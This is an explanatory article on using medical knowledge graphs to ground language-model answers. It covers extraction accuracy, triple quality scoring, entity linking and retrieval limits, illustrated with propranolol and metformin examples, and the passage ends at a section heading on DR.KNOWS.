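# Grounding medical language models in knowledge graphs: what graph evidence can and cannot guarantee

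## What a medical knowledge graph is and how its facts reach a language model

A medical knowledge graph is a database that stores facts about drugs, diseases, symptoms and genes as a network. Each entity is a point in the network, and each fact is a labelled link between two points. Researchers have built such graphs mostly to look for new uses for existing drugs. Developers now also use them with large language models. A program finds the part of the graph relevant to a medical question and gives it to the model with the question. Developers hope the model will then base its answer on those facts.

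That hope covers several claims. The graph might make answers more accurate or reduce the number of unsupported statements. It might also do little of either and mainly make answers easier to check. A system can achieve one of these without the others, so it helps to define some terms and follow one question from start to finish.

### Why a model needs facts from outside

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. Further training shapes it to answer questions. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from this training alone, without being given a document. Nobody can read a list of medical facts from the parameters, and the parameters don't record whether a statement came from a textbook or a web forum.

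Training of this kind also explains why the errors are fluent. Word prediction teaches grammar and tone extremely well, and a sentence that recommends the wrong drug has the same grammar and confident tone as one that recommends the right drug. Researchers call a plausible false output a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. In a talk with the same title, Vempala proposed deducting points for errors. If an error loses *c* points, a guess earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which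 is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, answering raises a model's average score only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. Below that, it does better to abstain. In a system that works from supplied evidence, abstaining means refusing to answer when the evidence is insufficient.

In retrieval, a program searches an outside collection before the model answers and copies what it finds into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it produces its first word. Text retrieval, which copies written passages, is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Graph retrieval copies facts from a knowledge graph. Developers often call this GraphRAG, though they use the same name for hybrids that also fetch passages. Developers use retrieval to supply facts that the model's training lacked or that have changed since,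 and to give readers something to compare the answer with.

In *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for graphs on the grounds that language models write fluently but lack a graph's structured and verifiable representation of knowledge. They call graphs "a source of truth" for language models, which is reasonable as an ambition but too strong as a description, because a graph's structure doesn't make its contents true. The structure does keep each fact as a separate item that a person can find, read, correct or delete, which is very hard to do with a model's parameters.

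### Triples, hops and paths

In the vocabulary of the field, the entities in a graph are nodes and the links between them are edges. Every edge has a type, such as "treats" or "causes". One edge together with the nodes at its two ends makes a triple, written as (subject, relation, object). Here are two, which between them contain three nodes:

(propranolol, treats, hypertension)

(propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma)

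A hop is one step along an edge, and a path is a chain of edges that connects two entities. Hypertension and asthma share no edge here, but they are two hops apart on a path through propranolol. A question is multi-hop if answering it takes two or more linked facts.

A bare triple cannot record a dose, a date or an exception. Some graphs attach such details to the edge as extra fields. Provenance, the record of which source each fact came from, is the most important of these for checking an answer. Wu and colleagues want every assertion in a biomedical graph to include its source, extraction method and type of evidence, but many graphs do not record all three.

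Two public resources recur in work on medical graphs. The US National Library of Medicine maintains the first, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which is largely a resource for names. Its biggest component, the Metathesaurus, groups terms with the same meaning into one concept with its own identifier, so a developer can treat "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as one thing. It also preserves the relations between concepts recorded in its source vocabularies. The May 2026 release contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 vocabularies, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026).

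Chandak, Huang and Zitnik built PrimeKG, a graph of medical facts, from 20 existing databases and ontologies (formal catalogues of terms and their relations), and describe it in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (2023). It has 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 edges, with separate edge types for a drug's indications, contraindications and off-label uses, which most other graphs lack. Those three types make up only about 1% of the edges, while about 70% record either which proteins are present in which parts of the body or how drugs relate to other drugs. The graph's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it contains on any particular clinical question. Chandak and colleagues downloaded their sources in 2021, and their published record for each edge gives only the relation's name and the index numbers of its two nodes. A reader who wants to know where a contraindication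 came from has to go back to the original databases.

### One question from start to finish

A patient with high blood pressure and asthma might ask whether propranolol is suitable. Propranolol is a beta-blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart. *About propranolol*, a patient guide from Britain's National Health Service, lists high blood pressure among its uses. The graph holds the two triples above. "Contraindicated" means a clinician should not give the drug to someone with that condition.

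**Extraction.** Both facts begin as prose. DrugCentral, a public drug database, reproduces the March 2024 revision of a US label for extended-release propranolol capsules. The label lists the management of hypertension as an indication and bronchial asthma as a contraindication. A curator or a program turns these sentences into triples. Even when this step works, it can lose information. The same label excludes hypertensive emergencies, but the triple (propranolol, treats, hypertension) has no slot for that exception. Programs also make outright mistakes, such as overlooking a "not".

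**Storage.** The database stores each triple under the identifiers of its nodes. A careful builder also records the triple's provenance, in this case the label, its revision date and the source sentence.

**Entity linking** matches each phrase a patient writes, such as "high blood pressure" or the brand name Beta-Prograne, to the right node in the graph. Ordinary words can be ambiguous. *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set* points out that the term "cold" in the UMLS maps to a low temperature, the common cold, the sensation of cold, a homeopathic medication and chronic obstructive lung disease (COLD). The system needs context to tell which one a patient means.

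**Retrieval.** The program collects the edges that join its three nodes, which gives it both triples. This toy graph has no other edges to collect, but a drug in PrimeKG has on average more than 300 edges to other drugs alone, so a real system needs a way to choose which edges to collect.

The program builds a prompt by writing out the two triples as lines of text and adding the patient's question, usually with an instruction to answer only from these facts. The graph is not used after this step. The model receives the facts as text, as it would from any document, and the instruction does not force it to use them.

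A good answer would be that propranolol treats high blood pressure but is contraindicated in asthma, so it is unsuitable for this patient, who should ask a doctor about other medicines. The system may attach a citation to each claim.

To check the answer, a person or another program splits it into separate statements and compares each with the triples. The claims about high blood pressure and asthma match directly. The conclusion that the drug does not suit this patient also depends on the patient having asthma, which comes from the question, not the graph.

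### Supported answers and correct answers

An answer that passes such a check can still be incorrect. A statement is supported if it follows from the evidence supplied, and correct if it is true. A statement is unsupported if the supplied or cited evidence does not establish it, even if it happens to be true.

Suppose the model adds that propranolol can narrow the airways because it blocks beta-2 receptors. This is true, and it is a helpful explanation for the patient. According to the label for the injectable form of the drug, also on DrugCentral, these receptors are in the smooth muscle of the bronchi, among other organs, and blocking them causes constriction. But neither triple mentions receptors, so the model must have drawn the sentence from its parametric knowledge. A checker that works from the two triples should flag the sentence as unsupported, even though it is true.

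Now suppose someone built the graph years ago and it also holds (beta-blockers, first-line treatment for, hypertension). If the model answers that beta-blockers are a first choice for high blood pressure, the answer follows from the evidence and will pass the check, but it is out of date. According to the drug reference text on Skyscape, most guidelines no longer recommend beta-blockers as the first treatment for hypertension, though the drugs may still suit patients with another compelling reason to take one. Wu and colleagues use the term "knowledge drift" for graph facts that fall behind current understanding. Comparing the answer with the same graph cannot reveal the problem, because the error is in the graph.

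The distinction affects what a test score means. Much of the evidence on medical question answering uses MedQA, a benchmark compiled from real and mock medical licensing exams and introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020). Its English part has 12,723 questions in the style of the US exam, each with four options and one right answer. Some ask for a single piece of knowledge. Others describe a patient at length and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment, which typically takes multi-hop reasoning. The score measures correctness, as the share of questions the system gets right. A right answer that the system picks by luck, or from parametric knowledge while ignoring everything it retrieved, counts the same as one it reasons out from the evidence.

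### Four conditions for a trustworthy answer

If support is not enough, what would be? For an answer that draws on a graph, four things have to hold together:

1. The facts in the graph are true and current.
2. The system retrieves the facts that the question needs.
3. The answer says only what those facts support.
4. The facts apply to this patient.

The stale triple about first-line treatment breaks the requirement that facts be current, and the remark about receptors breaks the requirement that the answer stay within its evidence. Retrieval failures are harder to notice. For example, the program might return (propranolol, treats, hypertension) but miss the contraindication for asthma. An answer that propranolol treats high blood pressure would be true and supported, but a patient with asthma may well take it to mean they can use the drug. If the answer also calls the drug safe for this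 patient, the model has treated a missing edge as evidence. An edge can be missing because there is no contraindication, because nobody recorded one, or because the search did not reach it, and the prompt alone does not show which. Even after a perfect retrieval, the model can mention the benefit and leave out the asthma warning. That answer also stays within the evidence, so the facts that the question needs have to reach the answer as well as the prompt.

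Whether the facts apply to the patient is the condition a graph is least able to guarantee, because its triples don't describe any particular patient. The NHS's *Who can and cannot take propranolol* lists asthma among the things to tell a doctor before starting the drug, along with diabetes, pregnancy, a slow heart rate and a history of depression. This is milder than the flat contraindication on the US label, so the relation in the graph depends partly on which document the builder used. The level at which the builder records a fact matters too. Beta-blockers differ in how selectively they act on the heart, and *An updated insight into the effect of β-adrenergic receptor antagonists* explains that their effect on breathing in people with asthma depends on that selectivity. A graph that stored the asthma warning once, for beta-blockers as a class, would apply it equally to drugs for which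 the evidence is different. The system also has only the facts about the patient that someone gives it. If the patient asks about high blood pressure without mentioning asthma, the system has no phrase to link to the asthma node, and the contraindication will stay out of the prompt unless the system looks up all of propranolol's contraindications anyway and asks about them.

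## Turning clinical text into graph facts

The two propranolol triples came from two lines of a drug label. A graph that covers a whole specialty needs tens of thousands of triples, and many builders now use language models to extract them from text. Errors at this stage are hard to catch later, because every later step uses the graph as the reference for what is correct.

### From a page to an edge

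In *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a graph from Chinese diabetes guidelines using all the usual stages. They removed headers, references and captions, then cut the remaining text into passages at paragraph or subsection breaks, splitting anything over 500 characters at the end of a sentence. Each passage kept its heading and a permanent identifier. If a cut separates a warning from its exception, a model that is given one passage at a time never receives them together.

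Three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus) then extract triples from every passage using the same prompt. Older systems used one program to find the entities and another to name the relations between them, but a language model does both at once. The models extracted 95,538 raw triples from the 1,905 passages.

Raw triples name the same thing in different ways, so the next stage maps them to a fixed vocabulary. Hu and colleagues built a library of accepted names from human-reviewed triples and standard terminologies such as the International Classification of Diseases, and had people confirm which names were synonyms. For relations, a program proposed pairs of names that looked alike or joined the same entities, and experts decided which to merge. The experts kept "indicated for" separate from "contraindicated for" but merged "may lead to" with "leads to" because they judged that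 the two differ only in wording. This second merge simplifies the graph, but it also states a possibility as a fact.

Once the names agree, a program can merge duplicate edges. Xie, Fang and Hu (2026) give unusually explicit rules for this in *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus*. Their corpus consists of abstracts about immune checkpoints, molecules that restrain the immune system and that some cancer drugs block. They first replace brand names with generic ones and gene aliases with official symbols. They then treat two edges as the same only if subject, relation and object all match. They ignore the source article in this comparison and keep it in a separate field on the edge, so two papers that report the same fact produce one edge.

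The last stage is to record the source of each fact. Hu and colleagues store the identifiers of the supporting passages with each triple, so a reader can trace a fact back to the guideline text. After expert review and clean-up, 15,636 triples from the main set of guidelines remained, about a sixth of the raw total.

### What a bare triple loses

The asthma warning shows how much can go missing even when every stage works. GGC Prescribing's *2.4. Beta-adrenoceptor blocking drugs*, part of the list of recommended medicines for the health service in Glasgow, advises that beta-blockers "should not be given" to patients with a history of asthma or bronchospasm. This includes cardioselective beta-blockers, which act mainly on the heart. The next sentence allows an exception. In rare situations where there is no alternative, a patient may have a cardioselective beta-blocker "with extreme caution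 under specialist supervision". A literal extraction gives three triples:

(beta-blocker, contraindicated in, asthma)

(beta-blocker, contraindicated in, bronchospasm)

(cardioselective beta-blocker, used in, asthma)

The third fact contradicts the first, because a cardioselective beta-blocker is a beta-blocker and nothing marks the third fact as an exception. If the extractor skips the third fact, the ban appears to have no exceptions.

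The triple preserves the negation only because the relation "contraindicated in" expresses it. If the list of relations contained only "used in" and "treats", the closest match to the first sentence would mean the opposite. The triple also changes the population. The advice applies to anyone with a *history* of asthma, including an adult who last had symptoms as a child, but the triple names only the disease.

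Extraction can also lose the strength of the advice. The NI Formulary, Northern Ireland's equivalent, has the softer wording that these patients "should usually" avoid beta-blockers. So does the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference, in the passage quoted by Primary Care Notebook's *Beta blocker in asthma*. All three documents can end up as the same triple. The British National Formulary also explains that beta-blockers can bring on bronchospasm. An extractor can store this as a separate triple, but has nowhere to record that it is the reason for the advice.

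A triple can also lose dosing advice, which could be dangerous. For heart failure, the NI Formulary advises prescribers to start beta-blockers at a very low dose and raise it slowly over weeks or months. A model given only (beta-blocker, treats, heart failure) would lack the information needed to advise against starting at the full dose. Severity can be lost in the same way, as with the hypertensive emergencies missing from the propranolol triple.

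Extra fields on each edge can recover some of this. The Glasgow advice might become two edges like these:

| Field | Warning | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Triple | (beta-blocker, contraindicated in, asthma) | (cardioselective beta-blocker, used in, asthma) |
| Population | History of asthma | History of asthma |
| Strength | Should not be given | May be used with extreme caution |
| Conditions | None | No alternative; specialist supervision |
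| Dose | Not stated | Not stated |
| Source | Glasgow formulary, section 2.4 | Glasgow formulary, section 2.4 |

Recording "not stated" is useful because a blank field could mean either that the source gave no dose or that the extractor missed it. But the fields help only if the extractor fills them in correctly and the retrieval program copies them into the prompt. The two edges are also still separate, so a search can return the exception without the warning.

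A simpler remedy is to keep the original wording. *Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* describes a pneumonia graph that has separate relation types for contraindications and dose adjustments and stores the guideline clause behind each triple. Hu and colleagues go further and retrieve guideline passages alongside the triples. One of their test questions asks which drugs need caution in patients with hyperuricaemia (high uric acid in the blood). The graph's triple listed diuretics as drugs to use with caution. The guideline passage added the clinically important distinction that the same drugs are contraindicated in gout, which high uric acid can cause.

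### How often extracted triples are wrong

The standard measures of extraction are precision, the share of extracted triples that are correct, and recall, the share of the facts in the text that the extractor found. Kang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *An evidence-weighted knowledge framework with path-aware reasoning for personalized lifestyle management*. They had the model DeepSeek V3.2-Exp extract facts about diet, sleep, exercise and chronic disease from abstracts in PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers. Experts marked up 200 of the abstracts by hand and found 619 triples. The model produced 631, of which 557 were right, and missed 62. Many of the wrong triples named a real relation but left out the population or the conditions of the treatment.

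*MEDAKA (2025)* describes a graph built from drug leaflets, and people checked every triple from 100 of the leaflets. *GraphMERT (2025)* compares graphs about diabetes and uses language models to judge them.

| Graph | Text | Judge | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDAKA | Drug leaflets | People | 96.6% of 3,549 |
| Xie and colleagues, four models pooled | Cancer abstracts | Two experts | 91.4% of 151 |
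| Kang and colleagues | Lifestyle abstracts | Three experts | 88.2% of 631 |
| Hu and colleagues, triples that best fit the graph's rules | 2024 diabetes guideline | Experts | 47.6% (estimate) |
| GraphMERT, extraction by Qwen3-32B | Diabetes texts | Qwen3-32B | 43.0% |
| GraphMERT, the same triples | Diabetes texts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.0% |

These results don't give a single error rate for medical extraction, probably partly because the source texts differ. A leaflet lists side effects and ingredients under fixed headings, whereas guidelines contain many conditional statements. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of systems that help keep guidelines up to date, describes an evaluation consistent with this explanation, in which language models were 77% accurate overall but only 29–40% accurate on complex items.

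The choice of judge also explains some of the spread, since the two *GraphMERT* rows describe the same triples. Qwen3-32B accepted 53.4% of a set taken from the curated UMLS vocabulary resource, while Gemini accepted 82.5%. It seems more likely that Qwen was a poor judge than that nearly half of the UMLS sample was wrong. The ranking is more informative than the scores. Both judges rated the output of a specialised model with 80 million parameters above that of Qwen3-32B, which is 400 times larger. The larger model's errors included (diabetes, has finding site, urban area), in which it took "site" to mean a geographic location, although the relation requires a part of the body.

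Human judges also need a clear standard. The two experts who worked for Xie and colleagues agreed on only 55% of triples at first, but on 92% once they had written rules. Under those rules, they judged only whether the cited sentence supported the triple, so "correct" here means faithful to the abstract, which could itself be wrong.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much graphs built by different models overlap, which precision does not show. They gave four models the same 9,978 abstracts, prompt and list of entity types. Each model's triples were mostly right, but the models extracted different facts, and any two of the resulting graphs shared only 6–11% of their combined edges. An edge may therefore be missing from such a graph just because the builder picked one model over another. Keeping only the edges that all four models found did not help much. This filter discarded about 96%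 of the edges, and outside databases supported 42.3% of those that remained, against 37.7% for the best single model, a gap within the margin of error.

A second model can correct the first model's extractions, but it can also introduce errors. Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Thinking review the extracted triples. It flagged 43 and repaired 29 of the 32 that were wrong. The other 11 had been correct, and the repair step made all of them wrong. Precision still rose from 88.2% to 91.1%.

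### A quality score for each triple

If a graph is bound to contain errors, it would help to know which triples to trust. Hu and colleagues give each triple *t* a score between 0 and 1 and keep it in the graph for use at the time of answering:

Q(t) = λ·SchemaConf(t) + (1 − λ)·EvidScore(t)

The weight λ is 0.3 in the experiments. SchemaConf measures how well the triple fits the graph's schema, the rules for which types of entity each relation may join. It combines four checks: whether the entity names are known (weight 0.30), the relation is known (0.25), the entity types suit the relation (0.35) and the triple's direction is correct (0.10). EvidScore measures support for the triple by combining the share of the extracting models that found it (0.30), the number of passages it came from on a logarithmic scale (0.20) and human review (0.50). The review value is 1 for a triple that a person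 has accepted and 0.5 for one that nobody has looked at.

Two invented triples about metformin, a diabetes drug, serve as examples. The first is (metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney disease). It is perfectly formed, so SchemaConf is 1. All three models extracted it, it appears in three passages, and an expert accepted it. The most frequent triple in the corpus appears in six passages, so the passage count contributes log(1 + 3)/log(1 + 6), or 0.71.

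EvidScore = 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.71 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.942

Q = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.942 = 0.96

The second triple is (metformin, contraindicated in, kidney disease). One model extracted it from one passage but dropped the word "severe", and nobody has reviewed it. SchemaConf is still 1 because "kidney disease" is a known disease and fits the relation just as well.

EvidScore = 0.30 × 0.33 + 0.20 × 0.36 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.421

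Q = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.421 = 0.59

Hu and colleagues call triples "core" if they score at least 0.85, "extended" if they score from 0.70 to below 0.85, and "exploratory" if they score lower. This correctly makes the first triple core and the second exploratory, but the structural half of the score did not help produce that result.

With these weights, an unreviewed triple cannot become core, because it can score at most 0.825. But when nobody has reviewed any triple in a batch, the method drops the review term and divides its weight among the other terms. This happened with the 2024 edition of the national diabetes guideline, which the team used as a test. The passage count dropped out as well, so EvidScore equalled the share of models that agreed. If all three models had left out "severe", the false triple would have scored 1. Experts labelled 1,888 triples from that edition and found 859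 wrong, 82 of which had come from all three models. Any of those 82 would count as core if its SchemaConf was at least 0.5.

Still, the score helps separate correct triples from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct triple scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the 1,888 triples, Q had an AUC of 0.748, against 0.703 for EvidScore alone and 0.645 for SchemaConf alone. On 300 triples from the original guidelines, adding SchemaConf barely changed EvidScore's ranking. It helped only when the guideline edition and the extracting models changed.

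A triple's structure is a weak guide to its accuracy because a false triple can be well formed. Of the 859 wrong triples, 58% contradicted the source passage or had no support in it. Another 7% were like the metformin example, true under some condition that the triple left out.

Hu and colleagues also report that grading triples by SchemaConf keeps about twice as many correct triples as a strict structural filter, roughly 6,300 against 3,150. By the same estimates, it also keeps about twice as many wrong ones, 6,900 against 3,200. They then added some 19,000 triples from the 2024 edition to the graph used to answer questions. More than half of that graph therefore comes from the edition in which fewer than half of even the best-formed triples were correct.

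### What the score did for the answers

The team tested the graph on 440 questions about the guidelines, 301 of which have a known set of triples that a good answer must include. The full system retrieves triples and passages, ranks the triples partly by Q, and labels them by tier in the prompt, with instructions to treat the lower tiers with caution. The "oracle" version receives the required triples without searching for them.

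| Measure | Versions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Required knowledge omitted | No retrieval → full system | 16.3% → 5.3% |
| Required knowledge omitted | Retrieval without Q → ranking by Q | 8.3% → 5.0% |
| Answers that conflict with the evidence | No retrieval → full system | 16.3% → 2.7% |
| Answers that conflict with the evidence | Ranking by Q → ranking plus tier labels | 4.7% → 2.7% (not significant) |
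| Claims without sufficient support | No retrieval → full system | 72.1% → 28.8% |
| Evidence-grounded precision | Full system only | 81.6% |
| Clinicians' overall rating, out of 5 | No retrieval / full system / oracle | 4.21 / 4.68 / 4.80 |

Only the two middle comparisons can show what the quality score (Q) contributed, because the headline reductions compare a model that has no evidence with one that has everything. Retrieval without Q cut omissions from 16.3% to 8.3% of the 301 questions, a drop of 24, and ranking by Q removed ten more. The tier labels had no clear effect on conflicts, and omissions were marginally higher with them (5.3%) than without (5.0%).

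Evidence-grounded precision is the share of valid citations that support their claims, with half credit for partial support. The clinicians were two diabetes specialists who scored answers to 100 questions without knowing which system wrote them. They did not rate a version without Q, so their ratings show a preference for answers with evidence but not whether scoring that evidence helped.

Hu and colleagues wrote the questions from paths in their own graph, so the graph always contained the required fact. Still, 15 of the 16 remaining omissions were failures to retrieve that fact, which a quality score cannot fix. GLM-4-Plus helped extract the triples, wrote the answers and judged them. When two other models answered 60 of the questions, their results improved in the same direction, but GLM-4-Plus was still the judge. The most awkward problem is that a model can pass by repeating a false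 triple, because an answer counts as conflicting when it contradicts the graph or the guideline evidence.

### Graphs of patients and graphs on demand

Guideline graphs describe diseases in general, but *CliCARE*, by Li, Liang and colleagues, also builds a graph of each patient. The patients have cancer, and some of their hospital records span more than twenty years. One model condenses the older notes, another picks out events such as a diagnosis, a change of drug or a scan, and the system links these events to standard medical concepts. The resulting temporal knowledge graph records the date of each hospital visit and the order of events within it.

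A second graph holds the treatment guidelines, in which each path is a recommended sequence of steps. To find the path that fits the patient, the system compares every step with every event in the patient's history and adds up the best matches:

Score(patient, path) = sum over steps of the highest similarity between that step and any event

Similarity here is a number that measures how close two descriptions are in meaning. The sum ignores order, so a patient who had surgery before chemotherapy scores the same as one who had it afterwards. Longer paths also have more terms to add. A language model then re-ranks the top candidates using the patient's history, so the order of events can affect the ranking. The system uses the matched path and the history to write a summary and a recommendation.

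Three language models scored the output from 1 to 5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, summaries of records from a Chinese cancer hospital scored 4.98, against 2.74 with ordinary text retrieval. On cancer records from MIMIC-IV, a public US dataset, the scores were 4.40 and 3.56, and another graph method, MedRAG, scored slightly higher at 4.48. Most of the gain on the hospital records seems to come from organising the patient's history. The score was 4.54 without the re-ranking, but fell to 2.74 without the condensed patient graph, the same as with text retrieval. The language models' scores had a correlation of about 0.7 with those of three oncologists. Li and colleagues give no error rate for the events themselves, so the scores don't show how often the patient graph has a wrong date or lacks a drug.

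AMG-RAG (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2025) builds its graph around each question. A language model picks out the medical terms in the question and searches PubMed for each one. It then reads the results, proposes relations between pairs of terms and gives each relation a confidence score from 1 to 10. The system follows the higher-scoring edges, writes a short piece of reasoning for each term and combines these into an answer. *Adaptive Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering* describes the system, and its final version is titled *Agentic Medical Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering*.

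The confidence score measures how relevant two terms are to each other, not whether a claim about them is true. Under the scoring rules, a 10 means that the terms are "directly and strongly related". One edge in the graph joins botulism to myasthenia gravis, two distinct causes of muscle weakness, but its text gives only that they are directly related, which is too vague to check. Medical experts still gave this edge 9.5 out of 10 for relevance and accuracy.

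Language models did most of the grading of this graph and rated its relations 8.8 out of 10 on average. Physicians who looked at it found that an edge linking diltiazem and nitroglycerin in heart treatment was accurate, but that the graph lacked the contraindications for particular groups of patients, which the models had missed. The team then added these contraindications.

On MedQA, the system answered 73.9% of questions correctly with PubMed search and 67.2% without it. This shows that search helped, but it does not isolate the effect of the graph, because no version used the same PubMed text without first converting it into triples.

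### Facts that go out of date

A fresh search gives AMG-RAG access to new papers, but these don't necessarily reflect current medical advice, and Rezaei and colleagues list structured access to treatment guidelines as future work. Their procedure also only adds edges, with no step for withdrawing one when later evidence contradicts it.

Guidelines change, sometimes by a single number. In November 2025 the Global Initiative for Asthma, or GINA (2025), corrected a page of its yearly report that gave the dose of nebulised salbutamol for young children having an asthma attack as 0.25 mg instead of 2.5 mg. Other pages already had the right figure, so a graph built before the correction could hold both doses. GINA (2026) has since issued a new edition. A builder who stored the edition and page with each triple can find the affected edges and replace them. Without that provenance, the only safe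 course is to extract everything again. Some builders also don't start from the latest edition. The pneumonia graph described earlier, for example, draws on a Chinese guideline from 2016.

Quality scores can make the problem worse. Kang and colleagues weight each study by its design, with 0.90 for a randomised trial and 0.45 for a cross-sectional study, which observes people at one point in time. They calculate an edge's confidence as 1 minus the product of (1 − *w*) across all the studies behind it, where *w* is each study's weight. This confidence does track accuracy, as 16.1% of low-confidence triples were wrong, against 5.6% of high-confidence ones. But adding studies can only raise it. Four cross-sectional studies give 1 − 0.55⁴, or 0.91, which is more than one randomised trial, and a later trial that finds the opposite does not lower the old edge's confidence.

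*MedKGent (2025)* describes how language-model agents build a graph of about three million edges that is designed to evolve over time. Its edges have confidence scores, but many of the scores are 0.95, so they give little basis for choosing between an old claim and a new one.

Hu and colleagues' score, Q, has no term for date. Small repairs take little work with their method, since a revision means rescoring only the triples it affects and a reviewer can delete a false triple, but somebody has to notice the problem first. A withdrawn recommendation that appears in three old passages and once passed expert review keeps its score of 0.96, while the advice that replaced it, found by one model in one new passage, starts at 0.59.

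## Finding the facts that bear on a question

Even an accurate graph is too big to put in a prompt, and a question about one patient may need only two of PrimeKG's four million edges. Developers search graphs with four main methods, which they often combine.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour expansion | Nodes that match the question | The edges around those nodes | A size limit cuts the fact that matters |
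| Path ranking | The matched nodes and the full question or patient note | The highest-scoring paths | A path resembles the case but is irrelevant to it |
| Database query | The question and a list of the graph's node and edge types | Everything that fits the query exactly | The query asks for the wrong relation |
| Summary search | The question and ready-made summaries of graph regions | The closest summaries, or the region behind one | The summary leaves out the detail |

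### Matching the question to nodes

Neighbour expansion and path ranking both start with entity linking, so linking mistakes affect every later step. In *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 systems that use the UMLS. Seventeen named their linking program, but none reported how much of each test question it linked. The reviewers also checked two common linkers by hand on 40 answer options from MedQA. Only 46.7% of the links from scispaCy, the most popular linker, and 35.6% of those from MetaMap were correct. The rest were wrong or too general to be useful. Although a smaller share of its links were correct, MetaMap found at least one correct concept for all 40 options, while scispaCy did so for 36.

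A system that fails to link text to concepts in the graph may retrieve no relevant facts. QA-GNN (2021) looks for paths between concepts in the question and concepts in each answer option. Zeng and colleagues inspected its files and found that it had linked no concepts in 58.8% of the MedQA answer options. When this happens, its code inserts ethanol as a stand-in, whatever the question is about. Accuracy was 37.4% with the stand-ins and 37.9% when retrieval was skipped in these cases.

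Language models can also do the linking, but they are unreliable when they work from memory. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to label medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that is part of the UMLS. Between 11% and 19% of their codes did not exist in the current US edition. When the models chose from five candidates supplied by a search program, they gave almost no nonexistent codes, but their labels did not improve. For Opus 4.6, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 61% to 23%.

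These accuracy figures need some caution, because Born and colleagues work for a company with a competing linker and used a commercial linking program to help label the test data. They acknowledge that this favours their own product. The count of invented codes doesn't depend on those labels. In graph retrieval, an invented code does less harm than a real code for the wrong concept. A program can detect the failed lookup of an invented code, but the wrong code retrieves real facts about something else.

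Patients add a further difficulty because they rarely use clinical terms. Developers can translate lay wording with a dictionary. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) describes one with 71,386 entries, compiled for a study of clinical notes and based partly on the Consumer Health Vocabulary, which links everyday expressions to UMLS concepts. Such a dictionary can translate only the phrases it lists, and it cannot turn a symptom into a diagnosis. If the patient in the propranolol example writes "I get wheezy every spring", a good linker will find the node for wheezing but not the node for asthma.

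### Expanding to neighbours, and the cost of a cap

Once the program has its starting nodes, the simplest method is to collect every edge within a fixed number of hops, but the results quickly become unmanageable. For MedQA questions, Zeng and colleagues found that joining all the linked concepts within two hops produced an average of 46,871 nodes from the full UMLS. Keeping only paths from a question concept to an answer concept reduced the average to 537. This filtering needs a list of possible answers, so it works for multiple-choice exam questions but not for questions from patients.

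Most systems therefore cap the number of nodes they keep. QA-GNN and two related systems score the nodes for relevance and keep at most 200 for each pair of question and answer option. Between 70% and 73% of the pairs exceeded this limit, and an average of only about 1.5 answer concepts per pair remained after the cut.

A cap could easily remove the asthma warning from the propranolol example. Suppose the propranolol node has 340 edges, most of them to other drugs, and the program keeps the first 50 that the database returns. If their order has nothing to do with the question, the contraindication has a 50/340, or 15%, chance of reaching the model. The most misleading outcome is that the program keeps (propranolol, treats, hypertension) and drops (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma):

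50/340 × 290/339 = 0.126, or about 13%

Ranking the edges by their similarity to the question would probably keep the warning if the patient wrote "asthma", but if the patient wrote "wheezy", hundreds of edges about blood pressure and other drugs might rank above it. A safer design exempts contraindications from the cap. The program first fetches every contraindication for any drug in the question, then fills the remaining space with other facts.

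Raising the cap creates other problems. *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a hospital system in which searches across all patients returned more text than the model, GPT-4o-mini, could accept. Retrieving too much can also be a problem when the text fits. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) reports that on a medical test set, graph methods found more of the relevant evidence than text retrieval did, but also brought in so much irrelevant material that the answers got worse.

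Changing the graph may make little difference to the answers, because so much is lost or diluted along the way. Zeng and colleagues retrained QA-GNN with six versions of the UMLS, and its MedQA accuracy stayed between 37.5% and 38.7%. With an empty graph it was 37.4%, a difference within the variation between training runs. A similar system, GreaseLM, scored between 37.7% and 39.3% with a graph and 36.7% without one, so the graph may have helped. Both systems use small language models far weaker than current ones.

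### Ranking paths with a learned model: DR.KNOWS

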